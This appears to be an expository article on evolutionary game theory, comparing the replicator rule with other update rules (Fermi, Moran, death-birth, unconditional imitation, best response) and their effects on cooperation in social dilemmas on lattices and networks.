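# Replicator Dynamics and Other Update Rules in Spatial Social Dilemmas

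## What is stationary cooperation, and what happens without a network?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which individuals play games with one another. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. Much of the field concerns social dilemmas, which are games in which everybody does better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each player usually has some reason to defect. In the spatial version, players sit on a network and play only with their neighbours. After each round, they keep or change their strategies according to a fixed procedure called the update rule.

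In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May found that cooperators can survive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest of the common social dilemmas, if the players occupy a square lattice. Their players used unconditional imitation, in which each player copies its best-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Moyano and Sánchez, 2008) points out that the same game on a square lattice can end in full defection if the players follow the replicator rule instead. Under that rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and, if the neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. On a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, cooperators died out under this rule however small the temptation to defect.

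### The games

Most of this literature uses games with two players and two strategies, which can be described by two numbers. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S (for "sucker") and the defector gets T (for "temptation"). A negative S makes cooperation risky, because a cooperator may do worse than if both had defected. A T above 1 makes defection tempting, because a player earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) varies S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, which gives four games.

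| Game | S | T | Reason to defect | Outcome in a large population without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | above 0 | below 1 | none | full cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | below 0 | below 1 | risk | full cooperation or full defection, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | above 0 | above 1 | temptation | a stable mixture |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | below 0 | above 1 | risk and temptation | full defection |

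The Stag Hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can abandon the other and catch a hare alone. In the Snowdrift game, also known as Hawk-Dove, a snowdrift blocks the road between two people. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but if one refuses, the other does better by clearing the road alone than by staying stuck.

Nowak and May's game, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, lies on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. It has S = 0, so a cooperator earns as much against a defector as another defector would, and T is the only free parameter. It is a mild test of cooperation, and the contrast between the two update rules does not hold in every harsher game. With S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 on a lattice with eight neighbours, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, found full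 defection under both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule.

In the donation game, another common special case, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. Dividing every payoff by b − c puts the game in the notation above, with S = −c/(b − c) and T = b/(b − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, S = −0.5 and T = 1.5, which is well inside the Prisoner's Dilemma region.

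### The replicator equation

The benchmark is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats it as a complete graph, a network in which every player is a neighbour of every other.

Let x be the fraction of cooperators. Cooperators and defectors face the same mix of opponents, so a cooperator earns on average f_C = x + (1 − x)S per game and a defector earns f_D = xT. Under the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, the per-head growth rate of a strategy is the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. With two strategies the average is x·f_C + (1 − x)·f_D, and the equation reduces to

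dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy, so a strategy that has died out does not return. In any mixture, cooperation grows when f_C − f_D is positive and declines when it is negative. In Harmony games cooperators always earn more and take over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they always earn less and disappear from any initial mixture. In the donation game, in its original units, the gap f_C − f_D is −c in every mixture. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma it is −(T − 1)x, so the decline slows as cooperators become rare but never reverses.

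In the other two games the gap changes sign at a mixed equilibrium, which follows from setting f_C equal to f_D:

x_e = S/(S + T − 1).

In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.2 and T = 1.8, the formula gives x_e = 0.2. If 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.28 and a defector 0.18, so cooperation spreads. If half cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.6 and a defector 0.9, so cooperation declines. Any population that starts with both strategies settles at 20% cooperators. Everyone then earns 0.36, less than the 1 they would earn under full cooperation, so the dilemma remains.

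In the Stag Hunt, the same formula gives a tipping point, which is x_e = 0.65 when S = −0.65 and T = 0.65. A population that starts with half its members cooperating moves to full defection, and one that starts with 70 per cent cooperating moves to full cooperation.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, set out the four assumptions behind the replicator equation: the population is infinitely large, individuals meet at random or play everyone, there are no mutations, and a strategy's growth is linear in the payoff difference. Putting players on a network removes random meeting, and replacing the replicator rule with another update rule generally removes the linearity. If a simulation changes both at once, comparing it with the replicator equation alone cannot separate their effects.

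Without a network, the choice of update rule usually has little effect on the final outcome. Moyano and Sánchez work through the example of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma in a population where everyone plays everyone. Every defector earns T times as much as every cooperator, so under unconditional imitation, where players copy the highest earner, all cooperators become defectors after one round. Under the replicator rule, a cooperator switches only if it happens to compare itself with a defector, and then only with some probability, so cooperation takes many rounds to disappear.

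### Play on a network

On a network, each player occupies a node, and the links determine who plays whom. In every round, a player chooses one action, plays the game once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Players then revise their strategies according to the update rule, the payoffs return to zero, and the next round begins. Players revise all at once in a synchronous simulation, and one at a time in random order in an asynchronous one.

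A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. If a fraction y of those neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns k(y + (1 − y)S) and a defector earns kyT. These are the well-mixed payoffs multiplied by k, except that the fraction of cooperators is now local and differs from player to player, so a cooperator can earn more than a defector. In a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.4 and eight neighbours, for example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 8, while a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2. This cannot happen in a well-mixed population, where all players face the same fraction of cooperators. The support that a fixed structure of contacts can give to cooperation in this way is called network reciprocity.

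The simplest networks are regular lattices, in which every player has the same number of nearest neighbours, either four or eight on a square grid and six on a triangular one. Modellers usually join opposite edges so that no player sits on a boundary. These lattices also differ in their clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. It is zero on the square grid with four neighbours, 0.4 on the triangular grid, and about 0.43 on the square grid with eight neighbours, where 12 of the 28 pairs of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other.

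In a random regular network, every player has the same number of partners, or degree, but the partners are assigned at random, without spatial order. As a control, Roca and colleagues compare each lattice with a random regular network of equal degree. A lattice both limits players to a few fixed partners and arranges those partners in space, and only this comparison separates the two effects.

Small-world networks are intermediate between lattices and random networks. Roca and colleagues start from a lattice and rewire a few links at random, with a probability of 0.01, while keeping each player's degree fixed. The resulting shortcuts make the average path between players much shorter but leave the clustering almost unchanged.

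In scale-free networks, unlike those where every player has the same degree, most players have few neighbours and a small number, the hubs, have very many. The share of players with degree k falls off as a power, k^(−γ), with γ typically between 2 and 3 (Cheng, Mei and colleagues, 2023, *Evolutionary Games on Networks*). A hub plays far more games per round than an ordinary player and, because payoffs add up over neighbours, can earn far more.

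### Measuring stationary cooperation

Stationary cooperation is the fraction of cooperators once it has stopped drifting, averaged over time and over many simulation runs. Averaging over time smooths out fluctuations within a run, and averaging over runs smooths out chance differences in the initial arrangement.

Roca and colleagues placed 10,000 players on each network, made a random half of them cooperators and ran 10,000 rounds. If the population had not become uniform by then, they averaged the fraction of cooperators over the last tenth of the run. They repeated this 100 times for each game on a 41 by 41 grid of S and T values. Cheng and colleagues describe several well-known studies that used a similar procedure, discarding the first 10,000 generations and averaging over the next 1,000.

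The length of a run can determine its result. An earlier comparison of update rules by Christoph Hauert stopped after 48 rounds on a lattice of 51 by 51 players, to keep the population's finite size from affecting the outcome. Roca and colleagues found that lattices of about this size need well over 1,000 rounds under random update rules. Near the dividing line between cooperation and defection in the Stag Hunt, clusters of cooperators may take a long time to fill the lattice, and stopping early measures them before they finish growing. Their objection to short runs is convincing because researchers can test for the effect of finite size by enlarging the population, whereas a short run only adds an error of unknown size.

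Averaging over runs can also hide differences between them. A stationary cooperation of 0.5 may mean that cooperators made up half the population in each of 100 runs, or that 50 runs ended in full cooperation and 50 in full defection.

### Why a mixture is often only a plateau

The fraction of cooperators can level off and later change again. Players who imitate others can copy only strategies that someone still uses, so a strategy that disappears cannot return. Full cooperation and full defection are therefore absorbing states, which a population can enter but not leave.

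Suppose also that the update rule gives each player some chance of copying any neighbour, even one that earned less. The Fermi rule, in which the probability of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference, has this property. Then, on a connected network, some sequence of copying leads from any mixed state to a uniform population. A network of N players has only 2^N possible states, so the chance of such a sequence within some fixed number of rounds never falls below a positive minimum. Because this chance recurs for as long as the population is mixed, the population must eventually become uniform.

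The argument depends on the update rule. Players who use unconditional imitation never copy a worse-earning neighbour, so for some payoffs a straight border between cooperators and defectors freezes, as Roca and colleagues describe, and the mixture can last for ever. The argument also fails for rules that go beyond imitation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such rules innovative because a player can take up a strategy that has died out. One example is best response, in which a player switches to whatever would have earned the most against its neighbours' last moves.

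When absorption is certain, the important quantity is the time it takes. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculated this time for a well-mixed population in which one individual at a time reproduces in proportion to its payoff and its offspring replaces a random member. If the two strategies are identical, a single newcomer that takes over needs N(N − 1) steps on average, or 9,900 in a population of 100. Takeover is faster than this when at least one strategy is stable on its own, as in the Stag Hunt. When the strategies coexist, as in Snowdrift, the time grows exponentially with population size.

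The end state can be misleading in the Snowdrift game with S = 0.2 and T = 1.8. Roca and colleagues studied almost the same game in a finite population, with a payoff of 0.01 for mutual defection, which moves the equilibrium level of cooperation to about 0.19. Their population always ended in full defection unless it started very close to full cooperation. But when players met many times between updates, the population first stayed near the replicator equation's mixture for an extremely long time. Mathematicians call such a state quasi-stationary, and *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) uses the physicists' word "metastable" when absorption takes much longer than anyone observes the system.

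Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on lattices and scale-free networks under the Fermi rule. The level of cooperation swung widely in single runs, but the average over 1,000 runs settled on a plateau, in some games for a very long time, before moving to its final value. The time to uniformity rose sharply at certain payoffs and became astronomically long in larger populations. Cheng and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting such plateaus as stable levels without asking how long they last. On a lattice of 10,000 players deep in the region of coexistence, no feasible run would reach uniformity, so the criticism affects what the plateau should be called more than its measured value. On a small lattice, or at payoffs where absorption is quick, a longer run can give a different level of cooperation.

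## How does the replicator rule work, and how do the other rules differ?

Most work on spatial social dilemmas uses one of eight update rules, and a single example shows how far apart they are.

Suppose each player in a network has four neighbours and plays a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 0 and T = 1.5. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.5. That neighbour earns 3 because three of its neighbours cooperate. The defector's other three neighbours also defect, earning 1.5, 0 and 0. The probability that this defector cooperates in the next round ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the rule.

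### Rules that compare payoffs

Under the replicator rule, player i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned more, i copies j's strategy with probability

p_ij = (π_j − π_i)/Φ,

where π_i and π_j are the total payoffs of the two players in the last round. If j earned the same or less, i keeps its strategy. The constant Φ keeps the probability from exceeding 1. Roca and colleagues set it to

Φ = max(k_i, k_j) × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)],

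which is the larger of the two players' degrees times the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a single game. In the example, Φ = 4 × 1.5 = 6. The defector picks the cooperator with probability 1/4 and then copies it with probability 1.5/6, which is also 1/4. Its chance of turning cooperator is therefore 0.0625, or one in sixteen.

The multiple replicator rule uses the same p_ij but checks all neighbours at once. A player keeps its strategy with a probability equal to the product of (1 − p_ij) over all its neighbours. If it switches, it copies neighbour j with probability proportional to p_ij. In the example, only the cooperator earned more than the defector, so the defector switches with probability 0.25. That is four times the probability under the replicator rule, because the defector no longer has to pick the cooperator first.

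Under unconditional imitation, the defector is certain to copy the cooperator, its best-earning neighbour. It would still do so if the cooperator had earned 2 instead of 3, because the rule depends only on the ranking of payoffs. Under the replicator rule, which depends on the size of the payoff difference, the chance of copying would fall to about 0.02.

The Fermi rule takes its name from a function in statistical physics. A player again picks one neighbour at random, and copies it with probability

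1/(1 + exp[−β(π_j − π_i)]).

The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the player copies with probability 1/2 whatever the payoffs. At very high β, it almost always copies a neighbour that earned more and almost never one that earned less. With β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.82 if it picks that neighbour, so its overall chance of copying it is about 0.20. A higher β can raise this chance only to 0.25, because the player compares itself with just one of its four neighbours. A player can also copy a neighbour that earned less. At β = 1, a cooperator earning 3 that compares itself with a defector earning 1.5 copies it with probability 0.18.

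### Rules in which strategies compete for a place

In the other imitative rules, payoffs act as weights in a lottery. Under the Moran rule, a player adopts the strategy of a neighbour or keeps its own, and the chance of ending up with j's strategy is

(π_j − Ψ)/Σ(π_m − Ψ),

where the sum runs over the player and all its neighbours. The constant Ψ is the largest degree in this group times min(0, S), and subtracting it prevents negative chances when S is negative. In the example Ψ is zero, and the payoffs in the lottery are 1.5 for the defector itself and 3, 1.5, 0 and 0 for its neighbours. The cooperator wins with probability 3/6 = 0.5.

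Under death-birth updating, a random player dies, and each neighbour takes the empty place with probability proportional to its fitness. The dead player's own payoff has no influence on the outcome. If fitness equals payoff, the cooperator takes the place with probability 3/4.5, or about 0.67.

Birth-death updating first picks one player from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness, and a copy of that player then replaces a random neighbour. The example defector's chance of becoming a cooperator in a given step therefore depends on every other player's payoff. If a copy of a neighbour replaces it, that neighbour is the cooperator with probability 0.67, as under death-birth updating, because all the neighbours have the same degree. Death-birth updating is equally likely to replace any player, whereas birth-death updating more often replaces players whose neighbours have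 high payoffs. This works against cooperators, because they raise their neighbours' payoffs.

Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, define fitness as 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. The probability of 0.67 assumes w = 1. At w = 0.01, the same cooperator fills the empty place with probability 0.255, barely more than the 0.25 of a random draw. Most mathematical results on these rules are for weak selection like this.

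*Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) divides update rules into genetic ones, in which players die and offspring replace them, and cultural ones, in which players stay and revise their strategies by comparison or copying. If players differ only in strategy, replacing a player with a neighbour's offspring is mathematically the same as having the player imitate that neighbour. The two differ when players also vary in an inherited trait, such as how much payoff they give up to help others, because an offspring inherits its parent's trait, while an imitator copies only the strategy and keeps its own trait. Most games in this literature have no such traits, so for them the division is a matter of interpretation.

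The names of these rules can mislead. Cimini and Sánchez use "Death-Birth" for the Moran rule, which includes the player itself among the candidates, while Ohtsuki and Nowak call that rule "imitation". The two rules called death-birth give chances of 0.5 and 0.67 in the example, so anyone comparing results has to check whether the player is one of the candidates. Ohtsuki and Nowak warn that their "imitation" differs from the "imitation dynamics" of earlier books, in which random pairs in a well-mixed population compare payoffs. Their "pairwise comparison" is the Fermi rule.

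### Best response

A player using best response takes whichever strategy would have earned more against its neighbours' last moves, without copying anyone. The defector in the example has one cooperating neighbour, so with S = 0 it would have earned 1 by cooperating. It earned 1.5 by defecting, so it keeps defecting. The cooperator's payoff of 3 does not matter, because the defector could not have earned that much from its own neighbours.

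In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S below zero, the best response is always to defect. In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.2 and T = 1.8, however, a player with four defecting neighbours earns 0 by defecting and would earn 0.8 by cooperating, so it cooperates even if there are no other cooperators in the network. Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012), in *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, also describe a random version of best response, in which a player revises its strategy only with probability p in each round.

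### The rules side by side

| Rule | Random or deterministic | Whom the player considers | Can it take over a worse earner's strategy? | Can an absent strategy reappear? | Chance that the example defector turns cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | random | one neighbour | no | no | 0.0625 |
| Multiple replicator | random | all neighbours | no | no | 0.25 |
| Fermi | random | one neighbour | yes | no | 0.20 (β = 1) |
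| Moran | random | all neighbours and itself | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Death-birth | random | all neighbours, without itself | yes | no | 0.67 (w = 1) |
| Birth-death | random | nobody; a parent from the whole population replaces a random neighbour | yes | no | depends on the whole population |
| Unconditional imitation | deterministic | all neighbours | no | no | 1 |
| Best response | deterministic | all neighbours' moves, not their payoffs | copies nobody | yes | 0 |

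The payoffs in the example can occur on a random regular network but not on a square lattice. On a lattice, two of the cooperator's three cooperating neighbours are also next to defecting neighbours of the example defector, so at least two of those defectors earn 1.5. A defector on a straight border with a large block of cooperators, for instance, has defecting neighbours that earn 1.5, 1.5 and 0. For this defector, the Moran chance falls to 0.4 and the death-birth chance to 0.5, and the other figures in the table stay the same.

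The rules also react differently to changes in the payoff scale. If every payoff in the game rises by 1, each player's total rises by 4. Payoff differences stay the same, and so do the chances under the replicator rule and unconditional imitation. Under the Moran rule, the defector's chance of becoming a cooperator drops from 0.5 to 0.27, because the differences are now smaller relative to the totals. If all payoffs double instead, the chance under the Moran rule does not change, but under the Fermi rule at β = 1 it rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Roca and colleagues treat both effects as changes in the intensity of selection. Results found with the Moran or Fermi rule therefore depend on the payoff scale as well as the game.

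### Where the replicator rule came from

The physicist Dirk Helbing arrived at the replicator rule in 1992 while looking for a basis for the replicator equation in individual behaviour. Biologists can justify the equation by reproduction, but reproduction does not explain how people change their behaviour. *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* starts from a general model of people who meet in pairs. After a meeting, a person may imitate the other, drop a behaviour that both share, or adopt a third behaviour as a compromise. The model reduces to the replicator equation, with an optional term for spontaneous changes, if imitation is the only effect of meetings and a person's readiness to imitate equals the other's advantage in expected success, or zero if the other has no advantage.

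This showed that the rule was sufficient to produce the equation, but gave no reason to use it. The economist Karl Schlag supplied one in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a 1996 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998. He studied individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Between choices, each sees the action and payoff of one other individual, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules under which an individual's expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the actions pay.

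Such a rule must be imitative, because an action that the individual has not seen might be the worst one available. Suppose that one individual earned x with one action and another earned y with a different action. The chance that the first switches to the second's action, minus the chance of the reverse switch, must equal σ(y − x) for some constant σ. This difference must be linear in payoffs because individuals want to respond to expected payoffs but see only actual ones, which include luck. Only a linear response is proportional, on average, to the difference in expected payoffs.

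The rule of copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose that action A always yields 0.2, while action B yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. An A user who observes a B user switches with probability 0.4, but a B user who observes an A user switches with probability 0.6, so a large population following this rule ends up with A, the worse action. If individuals instead copy someone who did better with a probability equal to the payoff difference, A users switch to B with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and B users switch to A with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The net flow of 0.2 towards B equals B's advantage in expected payoff.

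A larger σ brings faster improvement, but since no probability can exceed 1, σ can be at most one divided by the range of possible payoffs. The constant Φ in the network version serves the same purpose, since it is the largest payoff difference that two players could have. Several rules reach the maximum σ, but only under proportional imitation do individuals never copy someone who did worse. Proportional imitation also involves the least switching. Under another of these rules, an individual copies whoever it observes with a probability that depends only on how far its own payoff fell short of the maximum, and its expected improvement is just as large. Schlag finds in *Which one should I imitate?* that a variant of proportional imitation is optimal when each individual observes two others instead of one.

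This is a strong argument for the replicator rule under limited information, but it does not carry over to a social dilemma on a network. Schlag's individuals all face the same choice, so an action that earned one of them a high payoff can be expected to do the same for another. On a network, a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. If the example defector copies the cooperator that earned 3 and nobody else changes, its payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 in the next round. Schlag extends the result to games between two large populations, but the guarantee of improvement there assumes that the opposing population keeps its current mix of actions.

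### From the replicator rule to the replicator equation

In a well-mixed population, the replicator equation follows from the replicator rule in a few steps. Let x be the fraction of cooperators among N players, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs per game of a cooperator and a defector. Φ is then the range of payoffs in a single game. There are N(1 − x) defectors, and each picks a cooperator to compare itself with, with probability x. The expected number of defectors who turn cooperator in one round is

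N(1 − x) × x × max(f_C − f_D, 0)/Φ.

By the same reasoning, the expected number of cooperators who turn defector is

Nx × (1 − x) × max(f_D − f_C, 0)/Φ.

At most one of these numbers is above zero, because players never copy someone who earned less. Subtracting the second from the first gives Nx(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/Φ in either case. Dividing by N gives the expected change in x per round, and measuring time in units of Φ rounds removes the constant:

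dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

With S = 0, T = 1.5 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator earns 0.5 per game and a defector 0.75. The expected change is 0.25 × (−0.25)/1.5, or about −0.042, so cooperation falls from 50% to about 46% in one round.

The derivation concerns expected values, which describe an actual population closely only if it is large. *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, by Helbing, examines when this description becomes inaccurate, using the example of pedestrians who meet head-on and do well if both step to the same side. Left and right are equally good, and random fluctuations decide which becomes the custom. Averaged over many such populations, the share of people who step to the right stays at one half, although hardly any single population is near one half. The equation instead has a population move to whichever side its starting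 point favours. In Helbing's calculations, it began to depart from the true average once the variance in the number of people using a strategy exceeded about 4% of the squared mean. The Stag Hunt also has two stable outcomes, so the same problem can arise near its tipping point.

Other rules besides proportional imitation also lead to the replicator equation. The derivation uses only the difference between the flows in the two directions, so anything that adds equally to both cancels out. Helbing shows that a family of linear rules gives the same result, including rules under which people sometimes copy others who did worse. Schlag reached the same condition on net switching by asking what individuals should want.

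### Why the rules agree without a network

Other rules produce different equations, but in a well-mixed population these usually have the same end states. Under the Fermi rule, the flow from defection to cooperation minus the reverse flow is

x(1 − x) tanh[β(f_C − f_D)/2],

where the payoffs are now each player's totals. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same sign as its argument, so cooperation rises and falls in exactly the same situations as under the replicator equation. When β is small, the expression is nearly proportional to x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and the two equations differ only in speed. Under the Moran rule in a large population, the expected change per round is x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) divided by the average payoff, which mathematicians call the adjusted replicator equation. The average payoff alters the pace but not the direction.

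Unconditional imitation and best response change the population too abruptly for a differential equation to describe, but the article by Roca and colleagues on social networks shows why they reach the same end state as the replicator equation. Under unconditional imitation, the best earner each player finds always uses the strategy that is doing better, so the one-round takeover that Moyano and Sánchez describe in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma also happens in the other games. Under best response, everyone picks the same strategy, the one that earns more against the current population. In Harmony, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the strategy that is ahead stays ahead as it spreads, so the population stops at that end state, though only the replicator rule also reproduces the equation's path to it.

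Snowdrift is the exception, because a strategy in that game loses its advantage as it spreads. With S = 0.2 and T = 1.8, the replicator equation leads to 20% cooperators. Under unconditional imitation, if 10% cooperate at first, everybody becomes a cooperator at once, and the population stays there because no defector is left to copy. If half cooperate at first, everybody becomes a defector for good. Best response also overshoots 20% but does not get stuck. Defecting has the higher payoff when everyone cooperates, and cooperating does when everyone defects, so the whole population changes strategy every round.

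Both problems come from all players updating their strategies at the same time. If each player changes strategy only with some probability p per round, the fraction of cooperators settles into fluctuations around the equilibrium x_e, with a size of at most about p times the larger of x_e and 1 − x_e. With p = 0.01 and x_e = 0.2, the fluctuations are below one percentage point.

All these arguments depend on the population being well mixed, so that the same strategy earns more wherever players compare payoffs. Every rule then responds to the sign of f_C − f_D, and the rules differ only in how fast or how smoothly they respond. On a network, which strategy earns more can vary from place to place. The cooperator in the example earns twice as much as the defector beside it, but elsewhere a defector may earn more than the cooperators around it. The update rule then determines which of these local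 comparisons players make and how much weight each carries.

### Three meanings of "replicator dynamics on a network"

The phrase "replicator dynamics on a network" can refer to three models. The most literal is a simulation in which individual players on a network follow the replicator rule. Moyano and Sánchez saw cooperation die out on the square lattice in this model. Each player has a definite strategy, the outcome varies from run to run, and the model has no equation for the overall level of cooperation.

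Ohtsuki and Nowak's "replicator equation on graphs" describes the expected frequency of each strategy on a large network where everyone has the same degree k, above 2. It has the form of the ordinary replicator equation, with an extra payoff term for competition between neighbours. This term shrinks as k grows, so the equation approaches the ordinary one. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived the equation for birth-death, death-birth and Moran updating under weak selection, not for the replicator rule. The extra term is different for each of the three, and they found that the Fermi rule gives the same equation as birth-death updating.

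A third kind of model gives every node a replicator equation of its own. If x_v is the probability that the player at node v cooperates, then

dx_v/dt = x_v(1 − x_v)(f_C,v − f_D,v),

where f_C,v and f_D,v are the payoffs that cooperating and defecting would bring against that player's own neighbours. Nobody imitates anybody here. Each player weighs its own two options, as under best response, but shifts gradually between them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S below zero defecting always pays more, so every node drifts to defection whatever the network looks like, whereas the equation on graphs can favour cooperation in the same game if death-birth updating lies behind it.

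## What do simulations on lattices show when only the rule changes?

Between 1992 and 2004, simulations of social dilemmas on square lattices produced opposite results on whether a fixed neighbourhood helps cooperators. The studies used different games, different update rules or both, and at first it was unclear which difference mattered.

### Early results that seemed to conflict

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, each player played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with the eight players around it and with itself. Self-play gives a cooperator an extra payoff of 1 and a defector nothing, so this set-up is slightly better for cooperators than the games described so far. All players then revised their strategies at once by unconditional imitation. Many cooperators survived on the lattice even at high values of T, in clusters with defectors along the edges.

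Roca and colleagues ran the game with eight neighbours and again found far more cooperation than without a network, but the level did not fall smoothly as T rose. At exactly T = 1.4, it differed sharply from its values at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At that temptation, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven, and under a deterministic rule such a tie can change the outcome for the whole lattice.

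In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli applied the same approach to Snowdrift, which they called Hawk-Dove. They also used unconditional imitation and again found that the lattice favoured the cooperative strategy.

Hauert and Doebeli reported the opposite in 2004 for Snowdrift games with S = 2 − T and T between 1 and 2. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators in these games settles at 2 − T. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, the share was higher than this at low T but lower at medium and high T. This was surprising because Snowdrift is the milder dilemma, and cooperators survive in it even without a network. Their explanation was that Snowdrift's payoffs prevent cooperators from forming and enlarging compact clusters.

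Roca and colleagues doubted that Snowdrift payoffs themselves break up clusters. Nowak and May's game has S = 0, which puts it on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. If Snowdrift payoffs were the cause, raising S from zero to a tiny positive number would have to change the players' behaviour abruptly, but neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly at that border.

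The update rule did differ, however. Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, used unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule. In their 2012 article on social networks, Roca and colleagues ran the games with S = 2 − T under both rules on the same lattice. Unconditional imitation raised cooperation above the well-mixed level up to about T = 1.7 and lowered it at higher values. Under the replicator rule, the change from gain to loss came at about T = 1.15. At T = 1.5, therefore, the lattice raised cooperation under unconditional imitation and lowered it under the replicator rule.

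Marco Tomassini and colleagues had shown in 2006 that a lattice can raise or lower cooperation in Hawk-Dove (Snowdrift) games, depending on the update rule and on T. Sysi-Aho and colleagues had tried best response in 2005 and found a different pattern. It remained unclear whether this sensitivity to the update rule extended to the Prisoner's Dilemma, on which most claims about network reciprocity rested.

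### The same games under every rule

Roca and colleagues ran each update rule on three lattices, with four, six and eight neighbours, and on three random regular networks with the same degrees. Each combination of rule and network took 168,100 runs under the procedure described earlier.

They summarized the results with a cooperation index, the stationary fraction of cooperators averaged over all games of one kind. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average runs over S from −1 to 0 and T from 1 to 2. A well-mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating scores 1 in Harmony, 0.5 in the Stag Hunt, 0.5 in Snowdrift and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt scores 0.5 because half of its games end in full cooperation and half in full defection, whereas Snowdrift games end in mixtures that average one half.

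The table gives the index for three of the rules. It leaves out Harmony, where the index stayed above 0.99 throughout.

| Rule | Neighbours | Stag Hunt, lattice | Stag Hunt, random | Snowdrift, lattice | Snowdrift, random | Prisoner's Dilemma, lattice | Prisoner's Dilemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Replicator | 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
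| Replicator | 6 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Replicator | 8 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Moran | 4 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Moran | 6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Moran | 8 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Unconditional imitation | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Unconditional imitation | 6 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.357 | 0.092 |
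| Unconditional imitation | 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.204 | 0.071 |

Under the replicator rule, a network hardly changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its main effect is in the Stag Hunt, where the index rises from 0.50 to 0.83 on the lattice with eight neighbours. For example, when S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative moves to full defection, but Roca and colleagues found that a population with the same start on the lattice reaches full cooperation. In Snowdrift the replicator rule works against cooperators, lowering the index from 0.50 to about 0.40, a much smaller change than in the Stag Hunt.

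Two other random rules behave much like the replicator rule. On the lattice with eight neighbours, the multiple replicator rule scores 0.88 in the Stag Hunt, 0.42 in Snowdrift and 0.04 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Fermi rule with strong selection (β = 10) scores 0.75, 0.42 and 0.01.

Under the Moran rule, results are almost the same as in a well-mixed population. The only clear difference is a modest gain in cooperation in the Stag Hunt on lattices. Part of the reason may be the constant added to payoffs to keep the selection weights from going negative. With eight neighbours and S = −1, the rule adds 8 to every player's payoff. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators then has a weight of 16 instead of 8, and a defector with three cooperating neighbours at T = 1.5 has 12.5 instead of 4.5, so the cooperator's advantage shrinks from 78% to 28%. The constant can't be the whole explanation,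 because it is zero in Snowdrift, where results are just as close to those in a well-mixed population.

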